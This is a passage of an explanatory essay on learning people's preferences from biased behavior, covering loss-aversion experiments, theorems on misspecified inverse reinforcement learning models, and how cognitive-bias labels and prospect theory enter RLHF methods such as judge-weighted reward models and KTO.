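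In one task, half the boxes hold −$10 and the other half a positive amount, and participants say how large that amount must be before they prefer the boxes to getting nothing. If it is $16, the lottery is a coin toss between winning $16 and losing $10, and a loss-averse person may reasonably decline. The mirror pays (16 − 10)/2 = $3 for certain, so anyone who declines it gives up $3. Yet the apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, where λ was between 1.5 and nearly 2. People who departed from the average value in lotteries in the way prospect theory predicts tended to do so in mirrors too, with a correlation of 0.62 across all tasks. Oprea concludes that much of this behavior is a mistake people make when something is hard to value, and that it should not count when working out what is good for them.

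Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalyzed Oprea's data and attributed his results to a confusing design. About 75% of participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly valued mirrors correctly but still treated lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that this pattern holds for the median participant but not for the mean. Even among people who made no comprehension errors, the remaining valuation mistakes leaned in the direction of prospect theory, and those who made them with mirrors also tended to make them with lotteries. He added that the questions were meant to teach the rules, so an early wrong answer doesn't show that a participant was still confused later.

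Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, collected new data from more than 4,000 people. They emphasized that the riskless tasks involved no risk, and checked whether each participant had understood each one. Among people who weren't confused, caution over small stakes remained strong in the risky tasks but was much weaker in the riskless ones. The study did not focus on loss aversion, so this is indirect evidence about λ, but it suggests that Oprea's mirrors overstate how much of people's caution is error.

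This complicates the case for designing a helper that subtracts loss aversion. If Oprea is right, subtracting it is justified, but the helper could do better by telling people that the boxes pay $3. If his critics are right, loss aversion is more robust but also more likely to be something people want, so evidence that λ is real doesn't show that a helper should remove it.

### One number for everybody

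A fixed λ is also a problem because loss aversion varies widely between people. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, offered 1,000 US adults a coin toss to win $10 or lose $12, and 60% took it, compared with only 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. A group of 87 experts had predicted the students' answers almost exactly, but expected the general public to answer the same way.

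Across three representative samples, about half the participants were loss tolerant, meaning that their estimated λ was below 1. Most of the same 1,000 people preferred a certain $5.90 to a 50% chance of $15, so their loss tolerance did not reflect a general love of gambling. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive scores, which would be surprising if it were a simple error.

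If someone accepts the $12 toss, a learner with λ fixed at 2.25 that otherwise counts every dollar equally will calculate that the toss is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 12 = −$8.50 to her. It then has to attribute her choice to a random slip, a misjudged coin, or a pleasure in gambling worth at least $8.50 a toss. If it infers that she enjoys gambling, a helper will look for more tosses like this one, each of which costs her a dollar on average. In the surveys, loss-tolerant people were more likely to have gambled recently and had fewer financial assets, so some of them are probably among the people least able to afford these losses.

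The mug example goes wrong in a similar way. Someone who asks $4 for a mug but would have paid $6 for it is like the 30% who asked less for their lottery tickets than they would have paid. A learner that has only her asking price and divides it by 1.53 will estimate the mug's value to her at $2.62. Its helper would then accept an offer of $3, a dollar less than she asked for.

Averaging over such people can also hide real behavior. *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points* (Goette, Graeber and colleagues, 2020) gave about 1,000 people an object and let them swap it for another. Some of them also faced a 50% chance of being forced to swap even if they chose not to. Under the theory being tested, this threat should make loss-averse people more willing to swap, because swapping voluntarily removes the uncertainty about losing the object, and should make people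 with a λ below 1 less willing. The paper divided participants by attitudes it had estimated earlier with different objects, and the two groups moved in opposite directions, as predicted. It estimated that 38% of participants had a λ below 1. Across all participants, the threat changed the rate of swapping by only 0.4 percentage points, which on its own looks like a failure of the theory.

Estimating λ separately for each person would avoid some of these errors. In the 2025 paper by Chapman and colleagues, individual estimates were about as stable over six months as comparable measures of risk aversion, so they do capture something lasting. But the estimates came from bets, and the earlier surveys found that a person's attitude to bets hardly predicts the gap between her selling and buying prices. A learner that estimates λ from someone's bets therefore has little basis for predicting how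 much she would ask for a mug she owns.

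## How far a wrong bias model distorts the inferred values

A learner that misjudges how much someone values her mug harms her only if the error changes a decision. If it estimates $4.58 when the true value is $7, but nobody ever offers a price in between, a helper using that estimate will make the same decisions as it would with the true value.

Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every realistic behavior model contains some error, because a complete account of how preferences produce behavior would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. It therefore matters a great deal whether an almost correct model gives almost correct values. The theorems on this are mostly discouraging, but the experiments are more hopeful.

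### A definition of robustness

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the question precise. The learner assumes a behavior model f, but the person really follows a different model g. Either model turns a reward function into a policy. If R* is the person's true reward function, a learner with unlimited data sees the policy g(R*) and settles on some reward function R_h that explains it:

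f(R_h) = g(R*)

The model f is robust to g if R_h has the same best policies as R*, whatever R* is. A stricter version requires R_h to rank all policies in the same order as R*. This is useful because software often can't find the best policy and has to choose among mediocre ones.

### Where plain noise is good enough

Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can correctly identify the best policies even when the person isn't Boltzmann-rational. This is guaranteed if she takes every action at least sometimes and, in every situation, takes the best action more often than any other, whatever pattern her mistakes otherwise follow.

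Suppose someone values three lunches at 10, 9 and 0, and orders the best one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers that the best lunch is worth ln 8 ≈ 2.08 units more than either of the others. Both gaps are wrong, but the learner still orders the right lunch. If the kitchen runs out of that one, the learner has no reason to choose the second lunch over the third, because it values them equally. On the stricter test, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong value of β, which scales all the gaps by the same factor. A model that assumes people always choose perfectly isn't robust to any error on either test.

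A plain noise model can work better than a detailed bias model that doesn't fit. Suppose a person who does not discount the future chooses between 10 units today and 8 tomorrow, and takes the 10 units 70% of the time. A learner that assumes noisy choices without discounting, with the right noise parameter β, correctly infers that tomorrow's reward is worth 8. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting, with discount rate k = 1, treats her as counting tomorrow's reward at half its value, so it infers from the same choices that the reward is worth 16. An assistant that relies on this second learner corrects for the supposed bias by making her wait, and she gets 8 units instead of 10.

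The noise model fails when a person takes the worse action more often than the better one, as when a smoker wants to quit but smokes every day, or a procrastinator puts off a paper on eight days out of nine. These cases led researchers to build biases into their models.

It also fails for the person who sensibly doubts a promise. In the theorem, the best action is the one that is best under the learner's assumptions about the discount rate and the environment. If one of those assumptions is that every promised payment arrives, the best action is to wait for the $110, which the doubter usually doesn't do.

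### A loan that cancels at only one discount rate

Economists' estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so the discount rate a learner assumes is probably at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that a broad class of behavior models is not robust to any error in this rate. The class includes Boltzmann rationality and perfect choice, and probably every natural model with exponential discounting.

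The proof relies on a change to the rewards called potential shaping, which works like a loan. Give each situation s an arbitrary number Φ(s). A person who discounts by a factor γ₁ per step receives γ₁Φ(s′) on entering a situation s′ and pays back Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later:

new reward = old reward + γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

At the rate γ₁, the loan and its repayment cancel, so her behavior doesn't change. At another rate γ₂, they no longer cancel. Over a whole path, the extra terms add up to

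−Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂)·[Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + …]

The first term is the same for every path from the starting point s₀, so it can't affect a choice. The rest is (γ₁ − γ₂) times an arbitrary function Φ. However small the difference between the rates, a large enough Φ makes this part outweigh everything the person really cares about.

Suppose someone can go straight to work, which is worth 5, or stop at a cafe first. Under rewards A, she gets 3 for reaching the cafe and 2 for going on to work. Rewards B add a loan at the cafe, with Φ = 100 and γ₁ = 0.90. The loan adds γ₁Φ = 90 when she arrives and subtracts Φ = 100 when she goes on, so she gets 93 and then −98.

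| Discount factor per step | Straight to work | Cafe first, rewards A | Cafe first, rewards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 3 + 0.90 × 2 = 4.80 | 93 − 0.90 × 98 = 4.80 |
| 0.89 | 5 | 3 + 0.89 × 2 = 4.78 | 93 − 0.89 × 98 = 5.78 |

A learner that assumes a factor of 0.90 can't tell the two sets of rewards apart, because both predict the same behavior at that factor. If her true factor is 0.89, she would go straight to work under A and to the cafe under B.

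In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct policies. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that there is no such guarantee. It measures the distance between two reward functions from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Almost any two reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount rate is wrong at all, the inferred reward function cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

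The helper can avoid this problem by planning with the same wrong discount rate that the learner used, in the same environment, so that the two errors cancel. A Boltzmann learner's helper will then recommend whatever the person already does most often, but it could have imitated her without a reward function. The errors may no longer cancel when the helper uses the inferred rewards with a different discount rate or in a new environment. A helper that corrects someone's impatience deliberately uses a different rate.

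### When the bias model is exactly right

These theorems concern exponential discounting, so they don't cover a learner that assumes k = 1 for a hyperbolic discounter whose true k is 0.9. Skalse and Abate leave that case open in their later paper on non-exponential discounting, but they show that a learner can have a serious problem even if it knows the person's discount function exactly.

With k = 1, a reward one step away counts for half. Suppose the learner sees someone go out every Tuesday evening. She might be taking a class that takes 4 units of effort that evening and brings 10 units of benefit the next day, which she values at −4 + 10/2 = 1. Or she might be going to a bar that gives her 3 units of pleasure that evening and a hangover worth −4 the next day, which she values at 3 − 4/2 = 1. Both explanations predict the same behavior, so watching more Tuesdays won't show which is right.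 But once a helper removes the discounting, the class is worth 6 and the bar −1, so the helper should encourage her to go out in the first case and discourage her in the second.

The general result covers both naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. In almost any environment that ends after a limited number of steps, every reward function has another that produces the same behavior but has different best policies under exponential discounting. The exception is when the helper's discount factor matches the first step of the person's discount curve. At k = 1, the helper would have to halve the value of rewards with each step of delay, which would do little to correct the person's impatience. Even then, the ambiguity returns in some environments.

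The result also covers what Skalse and Abate call a resolute agent, who discounts hyperbolically from the starting point and then sticks to the original plan. The person who updates her beliefs about an uncertain promise makes the same choices as long as the promise has not been broken. A learner that allowed for resolute agents could predict her perfectly, but if its helper removed her discounting, it would remove a justified allowance for risk.

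The theorem applies to a learner that has only behavior from one environment and no prior knowledge about the rewards. Real learners usually have more information. A designer can tell the program that classes take effort and hangovers are unpleasant, which settles the Tuesday example. Observing the same person in other environments may also help, since a different delay between the evening and its consequences would affect the two explanations' predictions differently.

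### Errors about the world and about the options

An overconfident driver plans with the wrong probability of skidding. If the learner doesn't know this, it is wrong about the environment as she sees it, and the theoretical results for this kind of error are just as discouraging. Skalse and Abate prove that almost any sensible model can go badly wrong if the learner is even slightly wrong about what one action leads to in one situation.

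One example is an agent moving on a grid where the ground is slippery. When it tries to move right, it is equally likely to go right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any movement that ends up farther right and −1 for any that ends up farther left. A second gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed on the left. On slippery ground, trying to go right gives an average reward of 1 under both functions, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left gives −1, and trying to go up or down gives 0, so the agent's behavior there cannot distinguish the two functions. On dry ground, where the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, it goes right under the first function and left under the second.

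The learner can also be wrong about which actions were available. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if a learner treats an impossible action as available, it may infer that the person strongly prefers not to take it. A person who never swims because the local pool is closed may seem to dislike swimming. According to Skalse and Abate, work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan shows that such mistakes can be catastrophic.

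Another theorem applies even when no parameter is wrong. Suppose one person chooses tea over coffee 50.1% of the time and another does so 49.9% of the time, so that they behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. Because such cases exist, no behavior model that responds smoothly to rewards can guarantee that a tiny error in the observed behavior will cause only a small error in the ranking of policies. Excluding people with weak preferences doesn't restore the guarantee, because adding a large reward that is later taken back makes the rewards look big without changing the behavior. This is a weak argument against bias models in particular, since a learner with the correct model has the same problem whenever it estimates behavior from a limited number of observations.

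### When the damage stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion, although they start with an equally bad result. They measure the error in a behavior model by its KL divergence from the person's real behavior, which is zero when the two match exactly. They prove that when actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal, an arbitrarily small divergence can produce a squared error in the inferred rewards that is more than half the largest possible. If the possible rewards are unbounded, this error can be arbitrarily large.

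In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter determines whether she prefers low or high numbers. The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality, which is almost right. But if she has an extreme preference for low numbers, she is also a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in one tiny interval, which happens to contain the number the learner observes. If that number is 0.9, the learner infers that she prefers high numbers, when the best explanation is an extreme preference for low ones. The divergence between the model and her actual behavior can still be small, because the interval can be so narrow that she almost never picks a number in it.

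Nobody behaves like this, and Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial. Their main theorem excludes it with two assumptions. One is that exactly one reward function best fits the data. The other, strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downward, at a rate of at least c, as the reward parameters change. Roughly, this means that if a higher reward for chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, raising the reward further won't make her switch back. Under these assumptions,

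expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

so halving the error in the behavior model halves the maximum damage.

They also bound the divergence itself when the learner has the wrong discount rate. If there are A actions, no reward is larger than r, and the true and assumed factors are γ₁ and γ₂, it is at most

2·A·r·|γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

A linear bound can still be large, though. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.50 and 0.49, the divergence is at most 0.31. For more patient people, with factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the bound is 400. That barely limits the damage, because the model could still give the person's usual action a probability of about 1 in 10^174.

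The experiments give more support to the optimistic view. In three small grids, a simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth more, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The person either underestimated that percentage or discounted the future too steeply. A learner that assumed neither bias had to infer the goal's value. Its error grew with the divergence between its model of the person and the person's actual behavior, but less than proportionally.

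Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how the player steered. The simulated players misjudged the power of the engines in one version and were still learning the game in another.

They then recorded 10 real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these recordings and treated it as the true human policy. The learner's model began as a nearly perfect player, and as the researchers mixed in more of the human policy, the learner's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved. This is better evidence than most experiments on preference learning provide, because the researchers knew what the players were trying to do and could check the learner's answer.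 But they could improve the model this way only because they already had recordings of the behavior it was supposed to match.

Skalse and Abate object to the way Hong and colleagues measure errors. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but leaves the best policy the same, while a reward function with tiny values is very close to its opposite, even though they reward opposite behavior. They add that the assumption of a unique best-fitting reward function is false in most real cases. Hong and colleagues list both points as limitations. Their appendix also contains a simple navigation task that violates log-concavity.

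### How typical is the worst case?

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In each of Hong and colleagues' experiments, the learner had to infer only one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. With only one unknown number, the reward function can't add an arbitrary reward for entering each location and offset it with a penalty for leaving. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including one that gives 93 for entering a cafe and −98 for leaving it.

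Robustness is defined by the worst case, so a single strange pair of reward functions is enough to violate it. If the person's rewards almost certainly belong to some limited set and the learner searches only that set, a model that is robust within the set will almost always give a good answer. In the simplest case, where only one step in the environment carries any reward, the discount rate doesn't affect which policy is best, so the discount theorem no longer applies.

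The shaping formula also shows roughly how much a limit on the rewards helps. If Φ can't exceed 10 in size, the residue for factors of 0.90 and 0.89 is at most 0.01 × 10/(1 − 0.89) = 0.91. The damage is then proportional to the error in the discount rate, as in Hong and colleagues' bound. But with factors of 0.98 and 0.99, the maximum residue rises to 10. So the worst case becomes more realistic when people plan far ahead, and probably also when designers use large neural networks that can represent almost any reward function.

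Limiting the set of reward functions the learner considers is also risky, because the person's true reward function may not be in it. A designer who assumed that nobody would pay to stay at a cafe could be wrong about someone who meets her friends there.

Most of the mistakes in the earlier examples were large errors in the behavior model, such as treating a well-founded doubt as impatience or a driver's knowledge of the salt truck as overconfidence. A bound proportional to the error guarantees little when the error is this large. For a designer deciding whether to hard-code a bias, these ordinary errors seem to matter more than the possibility that using 0.89 instead of 0.90 will lead to disaster.

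### People whose biases reveal their preferences

Chan and colleagues used simulations to examine how much a large error in the bias model matters. They generated 20 random environments with 10 situations and two actions each, and gave each simulated person one of 64 possible reward functions. Some people were rational, and others had one of several biases at various strengths. The learner saw up to 30 actions and calculated the exact probability of each reward function.

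When the learner knew the bias, every type except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the learner identified the person's rewards better than it did for a perfectly rational person. Optimism helped most with 30 actions. Bias helps when it makes people with different preferences behave differently in situations where rational people might all do the same sensible thing.

In a driving simulation, a driver had to merge into traffic and had one of four possible sets of preferences, which differed partly in how much she cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever her preferences were. One who planned only three steps ahead did the same if she cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake if she cared a lot. The learner's log loss, which is lower when it gives the true preferences a higher probability, was 1.383 for the far-sighted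 driver and 0.690 for the short-sighted one. Giving all four sets equal probability would result in a loss of 1.386, so the learner had learned almost nothing about the far-sighted driver's preferences. For the short-sighted driver, it did about as well as if it had narrowed the four sets down to two.

The benefit depends on the learner having the right bias model. Treating biased people as Boltzmann-rational hurt inference far more than the difference between the easiest and hardest biases to read. In a gridworld, for example, a short-sighted person who couldn't see the larger reward went to a smaller one nearby, and the learner inferred that the smaller reward was worth almost as much as the larger one, or more. This doesn't contradict the theorem in favor of Boltzmann rationality, because a short-sighted person may usually take the worse action in some situations.

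In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a bias model helped even when it was partly wrong. They simulated two kinds of short-sighted people: those who discounted the future too steeply and those who ignored everything beyond a certain number of steps. A learner that mistook one kind for the other still did significantly better than one that treated their errors as random noise.

This is a good reason to include short-sightedness in the model for people who are short-sighted. But the comparisons between wrong models concern people with biases, so they don't measure the harm to an unbiased person when the learner is built to assume she has a bias, which is the danger with hard-coding. The simulations also leave out people with good reasons for what looks like a bias, such as the driver who knew about the salt truck.

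### Good predictions, wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans explain why checking a bias model's predictions may not reveal that the model is wrong. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers she enjoys boring work will predict her actions correctly on 99 of the 100 days, while one that correctly infers her goal but wrongly predicts she will take two Sundays off will be right on only 98.

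Suppose one learner mistakes a person's boring work for something she wants, while a second correctly infers what she wants but makes two trivial mistakes about her schedule. The first may still predict her actions more accurately, and if the designer chooses it for that reason, the helper will find her more boring work. The longer people work toward a goal before reaching it, the less a model's predictive accuracy depends on identifying that goal correctly.

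Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a learner that has correctly inferred a person's goal should also predict details better, such as which tasks the person does first and when they stop. They find this reasonable but not reassuring. A model can be closer to the truth about the underlying process and still make worse predictions. In language modeling, for example, researchers expected programs that analyzed the grammatical structure of sentences to predict the next word better than simpler programs that used only the preceding words, but this expectation turned out to be wrong.

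One suggested remedy is to give more weight to the predictions most closely tied to what the person values. In the example, day 100 would then count for more than the other 99 days. But the designer has to know in advance which day matters, and the data have to include it. Websites often record only part of a plan. A student may read course notes online every evening, then take the exam on paper and get an internship because of her grade. A learner trained only on records of the reading has little evidence that she was working toward anything.

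## Bias labels in the training of language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot learns from the choices of paid raters. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, usually without saying why. If the choices contain a bias, the chatbot can learn it.

Researchers have brought textbook biases into language model training in two different ways. Horter and colleagues give less weight to choices that look biased. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the value function of prospect theory to model what satisfies people, without correcting for the biases it describes. Other work from 2026 suggests that many odd judgments come from the question or the working conditions rather than from a bias in the rater's mind.

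### How picks become a reward model

The developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, and trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. The scores have to predict the raters' picks by the two-option Boltzmann formula with β = 1:

P(rater picks answer 1 over answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If 75% of raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, the best-fitting scores for the two answers differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength τ for moving away from the original model. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that, in the ideal result, each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/τ), where r is its score. With τ = 0.1, a gap of 1.10 multiplies the odds of answer 1 over answer 2 by 3^10, or about 59,000. So if three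 in four raters make the same mistake, the trained model may make it almost every time.

### Giving suspect picks less weight

Horter and colleagues add a judge, which is another language model. It reads the prompt, the two answers and the rater's pick, and estimates the probability D that the pick reflects a cognitive bias. The pick then gets the weight

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

which multiplies the difference in scores when the reward model trains on that pick. The threshold θ is the value of D at which the weight falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the larger of their two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A pick with D = 0.3 therefore got a weight of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 got 0.05, so the rule works almost like a switch.

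Horter and colleagues call β the rater's rationality, as in the Boltzmann formula, but their β depends on which answer she chose, while β is normally set before she chooses. Two raters who disagree about the same question therefore get different values, and the probabilities of the two picks no longer have to add up to 100%. This β is easier to understand as a weight on evidence than as a model of how people decide. On any one question, a single pick for the unbiased answer outweighs three picks for the biased one if its weight is more than three times the weight of each of the others.

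The questions came from two datasets. One is BRU, which Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*. An experienced psychologist developed its 205 multiple-choice questions, which cover eight biases.

| Bias | Questions | The mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate fallacy | 40 | Ignoring how common something is in general |
| Regression fallacy | 35 | Finding a cause for a result that merely moved back toward the average |
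| Insensitivity to sample size | 30 | Trusting a small sample as much as a large one |
| Overconfidence | 30 | Being too sure |
| Anchoring | 20 | Staying too close to a number mentioned earlier |
| Gambler's fallacy | 20 | Expecting luck to even out |
| Conjunction fallacy | 15 | Thinking two things together likelier than one of them alone |
| Sunk cost fallacy | 15 | Carrying on because of money already spent |

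The other, which Horter and colleagues call CogBias, comes from Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. Its 30,000 tests, set in management decisions, cover 30 biases, including hyperbolic discounting, loss aversion, the endowment effect and the planning fallacy. Malberg and colleagues built it to test language models and asked people not to train on it, but gave Horter and colleagues permission. Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping, which they count as a social bias.

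Each question was reduced to two answers, one unbiased and one biased. For each question, a program rather than a human rater marked the biased answer as preferred three times and the unbiased answer once. The table shows how often the trained models then gave the unbiased answer to new questions.

| Training | CogBias (2,900 test questions) | BRU (21 test questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | about 41% |
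| Ordinary RLHF on the simulated picks | about 1.7% | 9–10% |
| RLHF with the judge's weights | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The collapse under ordinary training is expected, since three of the four picks on a question outweigh the fourth. Other fixed values of β didn't help because they also treat all four picks alike. The theorem in favor of plain noise models doesn't apply here because most of the simulated picks are wrong.

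The improvement on CogBias is large, but the score of 67.6% is still modest, since guessing between two answers would be right half the time. The model did not get significantly worse at TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On BRU, the gain over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

### The judge supplies the answers

The judge for BRU was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which identified the more biased of two answers 98.0% of the time. The judge for CogBias was a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which did so 82.2% of the time after Horter and colleagues corrected its scores. They used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge tended to rate the less biased answer as more biased, and reversed its scores for those types.

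The trained model's success closely tracked the judge's. On the 21 types of bias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the weights raised the share of unbiased answers by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. On the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time, they raised it by at most one point. In another run, the simulated picks were split evenly between the two answers, so they contained no information about which was better. The model trained with the judge's weights got 82.7% right, almost exactly the judge's accuracy.

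In a further experiment, the weight depended only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, and not on the answer picked. Accuracy on BRU was then 9.4%, no better than with ordinary training. So the method works by replacing the majority's answer with the judge's, not by recovering the raters' true preferences from their picks. This helped here because the simulated raters knew nothing, but real raters often know something the judge doesn't.

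### What the answer key assumes

Replacing the majority's answer is a good idea only if the "unbiased" answer is better. In CogBias, the unbiased answer often isn't a fact that anyone could look up. Malberg and colleagues measure a bias by asking a question in two versions and comparing the answers. In their anchoring example, a marketing manager decides what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service on social media. One version asks only for the share, in steps of ten percentage points. The other first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. In its simplest form, the size of the bias score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so answers of 60% and 30% give a score of 0.5. Horter and colleagues treated the least biased option as correct and the most biased one as the competing answer.

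A program generated the 87, but the manager can't tell that from the question. At work, a colleague who asks whether she'll spend more than 87% probably has a reason, such as knowing what similar launches cost. If she then raises her figure a little, she is learning from the question. She couldn't express this as a rater in the experiment, because the middle options had been removed.

Questions about sample size are much safer to label. In a classic example, people judge whether a small hospital or a large one has more days when over 60% of the babies born are boys. If every birth has an even chance of being a boy, the answer is the small hospital, and no private knowledge could make the large hospital a sensible answer.

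It can make sense to finish a project that will lose money overall. Suppose a firm has spent $9 million on a $10 million project that will now earn only $2 million. It should finish, because spending the last $1 million brings in $2 million. If a question mentions the $9 million but leaves out the remaining cost, a rater may reasonably take the money spent as a sign that the project is nearly done and answer "continue". An answer key that treats this answer as the sunk cost fallacy would misread her reasoning. A well-written question avoids this by stating what is left to spend and to gain.

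For questions about overconfidence, the best answer may not be one of the two offered. In some of Zhong and colleagues' experiments, language models could also reply that they weren't sure, but this never counted as correct. When the prompt told GPT-4 to watch for cognitive biases in general, it gave that reply to all 30 overconfidence questions. Admitting uncertainty seems a reasonable response to a question designed to provoke overconfidence, but a model limited to two answers can't do it. Zhong and colleagues also argue that some biases are useful shortcuts, which makes their dataset a slightly odd source of answers to train toward.

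Horter and colleagues also give a medical example, in which a patient with heart failure comes in with chest pain and the doctor's response mentions only the asthma on the chart. They see this as a likely case of anchoring, and it probably is, but the judge reads only the text. If a doctor had examined a different patient and ruled out heart failure without writing that down, she would get the same low weight. Like the driver who knew about the salt truck, she would have a good reason that doesn't appear in the text. The simulation can't show how common such people are, because its biased answers come from a program that marks them three times out of four, not from people who might have a reason to choose them.

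The paper discusses the danger that letting a language model overrule what people explicitly say is paternalistic. It defends the method by saying that it reinterprets people only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown them to choose less rationally. This defense is strong for the gambler's fallacy, where probability theory settles the answer. It is weaker for loss aversion, which economists still dispute, and for hyperbolic discounting when the question doesn't say how certain the later payment is.

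### A loss factor that usually equals one

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) takes the opposite view of bias. If people dislike a bad answer more than they like a good one, a chatbot meant to please them should take that into account, much as a helper could count Alice's craving for the donut as part of what she values.

KTO learns from single answers that people have marked as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. Let r be the logarithm of how much likelier the model in training is to give an answer than the original model was. The reference point is z, the average of r over the answers the model would give. The value of an answer is then

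v = w_D · σ(b(r − z)) if the answer is desirable

v = w_U · σ(b(z − r)) if the answer is undesirable

where σ is the logistic function and b sets how quickly the value levels off. Training raises the average value by making desirable answers likelier and undesirable ones less likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced prospect theory's power function with this S-shaped curve because the exponent made training unstable. The weights w_D and w_U take the place of the loss factor λ.

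Following the textbook figure for loss aversion would mean setting w_U at 2.25 times w_D. By default, both weights equal 1, which means no loss aversion. Developers are supposed to change them mainly when they have many more examples of one kind. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the desirable examples together carry between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of the undesirable ones. With ten undesirable examples for each desirable one, w_U stays at 1 and w_D rises to between 10 and 15. Gains then count at least as much as losses, the reverse of what prospect theory would suggest. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, where a bad answer does more harm, they suggest giving the undesirable examples more weight. Both recommendations depend on the task and the data, and neither requires measuring how raters feel about losses.

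One of their experiments comes close to testing the textbook figure. With equal numbers of good and bad examples, they halved w_D, so that bad answers counted twice as much as good ones. The model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. Doubling w_D instead lowered it less, to 45.3%. Both changes slightly improved the score on a programming test. These tests measure whether answers are correct, so they can't show whether people are loss-averse about text. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that a value function for money gambles is "almost certainly different" from the way people judge writing.

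KTO nevertheless matched or beat DPO, a popular method that learns from pairs, in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On a test of school mathematics, replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's score from 40.0% to 53.5%. These results only weakly support prospect theory, because the successful versions mostly had equal weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer another explanation. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so KTO largely ignores answers with an extreme r, many of which may be mislabeled. It may also ignore examples that are difficult but important.

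KTO also does not protect a model from a mistaken majority. With equal weights, its updates favor whichever answer more people prefer, so it would presumably learn the biased answer from Horter and colleagues' simulated picks.

More recent work puts even less emphasis on the psychology. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026), which proposes a competing method, still mentions KTO's origin in prospect theory but presents the two weights as a way to handle unbalanced data. A developer probably chose the weights based on how many examples of each kind she had, but a reader who saw "loss aversion" in a list of KTO's settings could easily think she had assumed something about human nature.

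### Unclear questions and tired raters

Both methods assume that a judgment expresses a preference, perhaps a distorted one. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people also answer questions on which they have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for such answers in two public sets of ratings. In one of them, PRISM, the same person rated an exchange in which they typed "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A judge that looks at one comparison at a time, like the one in Horter and colleagues' method, can't detect this inconsistency.

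Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to faults in the rating process, such as careless reading, and one to a genuine view that hadn't settled. These shares describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how many of all ratings lack a real opinion. The sorting also depends on the researchers' judgment of what a person could have an opinion about.

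The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. If a rater has no opinion about a greeting, the developer should drop the rating. If raters disagree because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, the developer should rewrite the instructions. Neither kind of rater has made an error of reasoning, so using a bias model would be a mistake, like estimating a loss factor for the mug owner who had misunderstood the pricing procedure.

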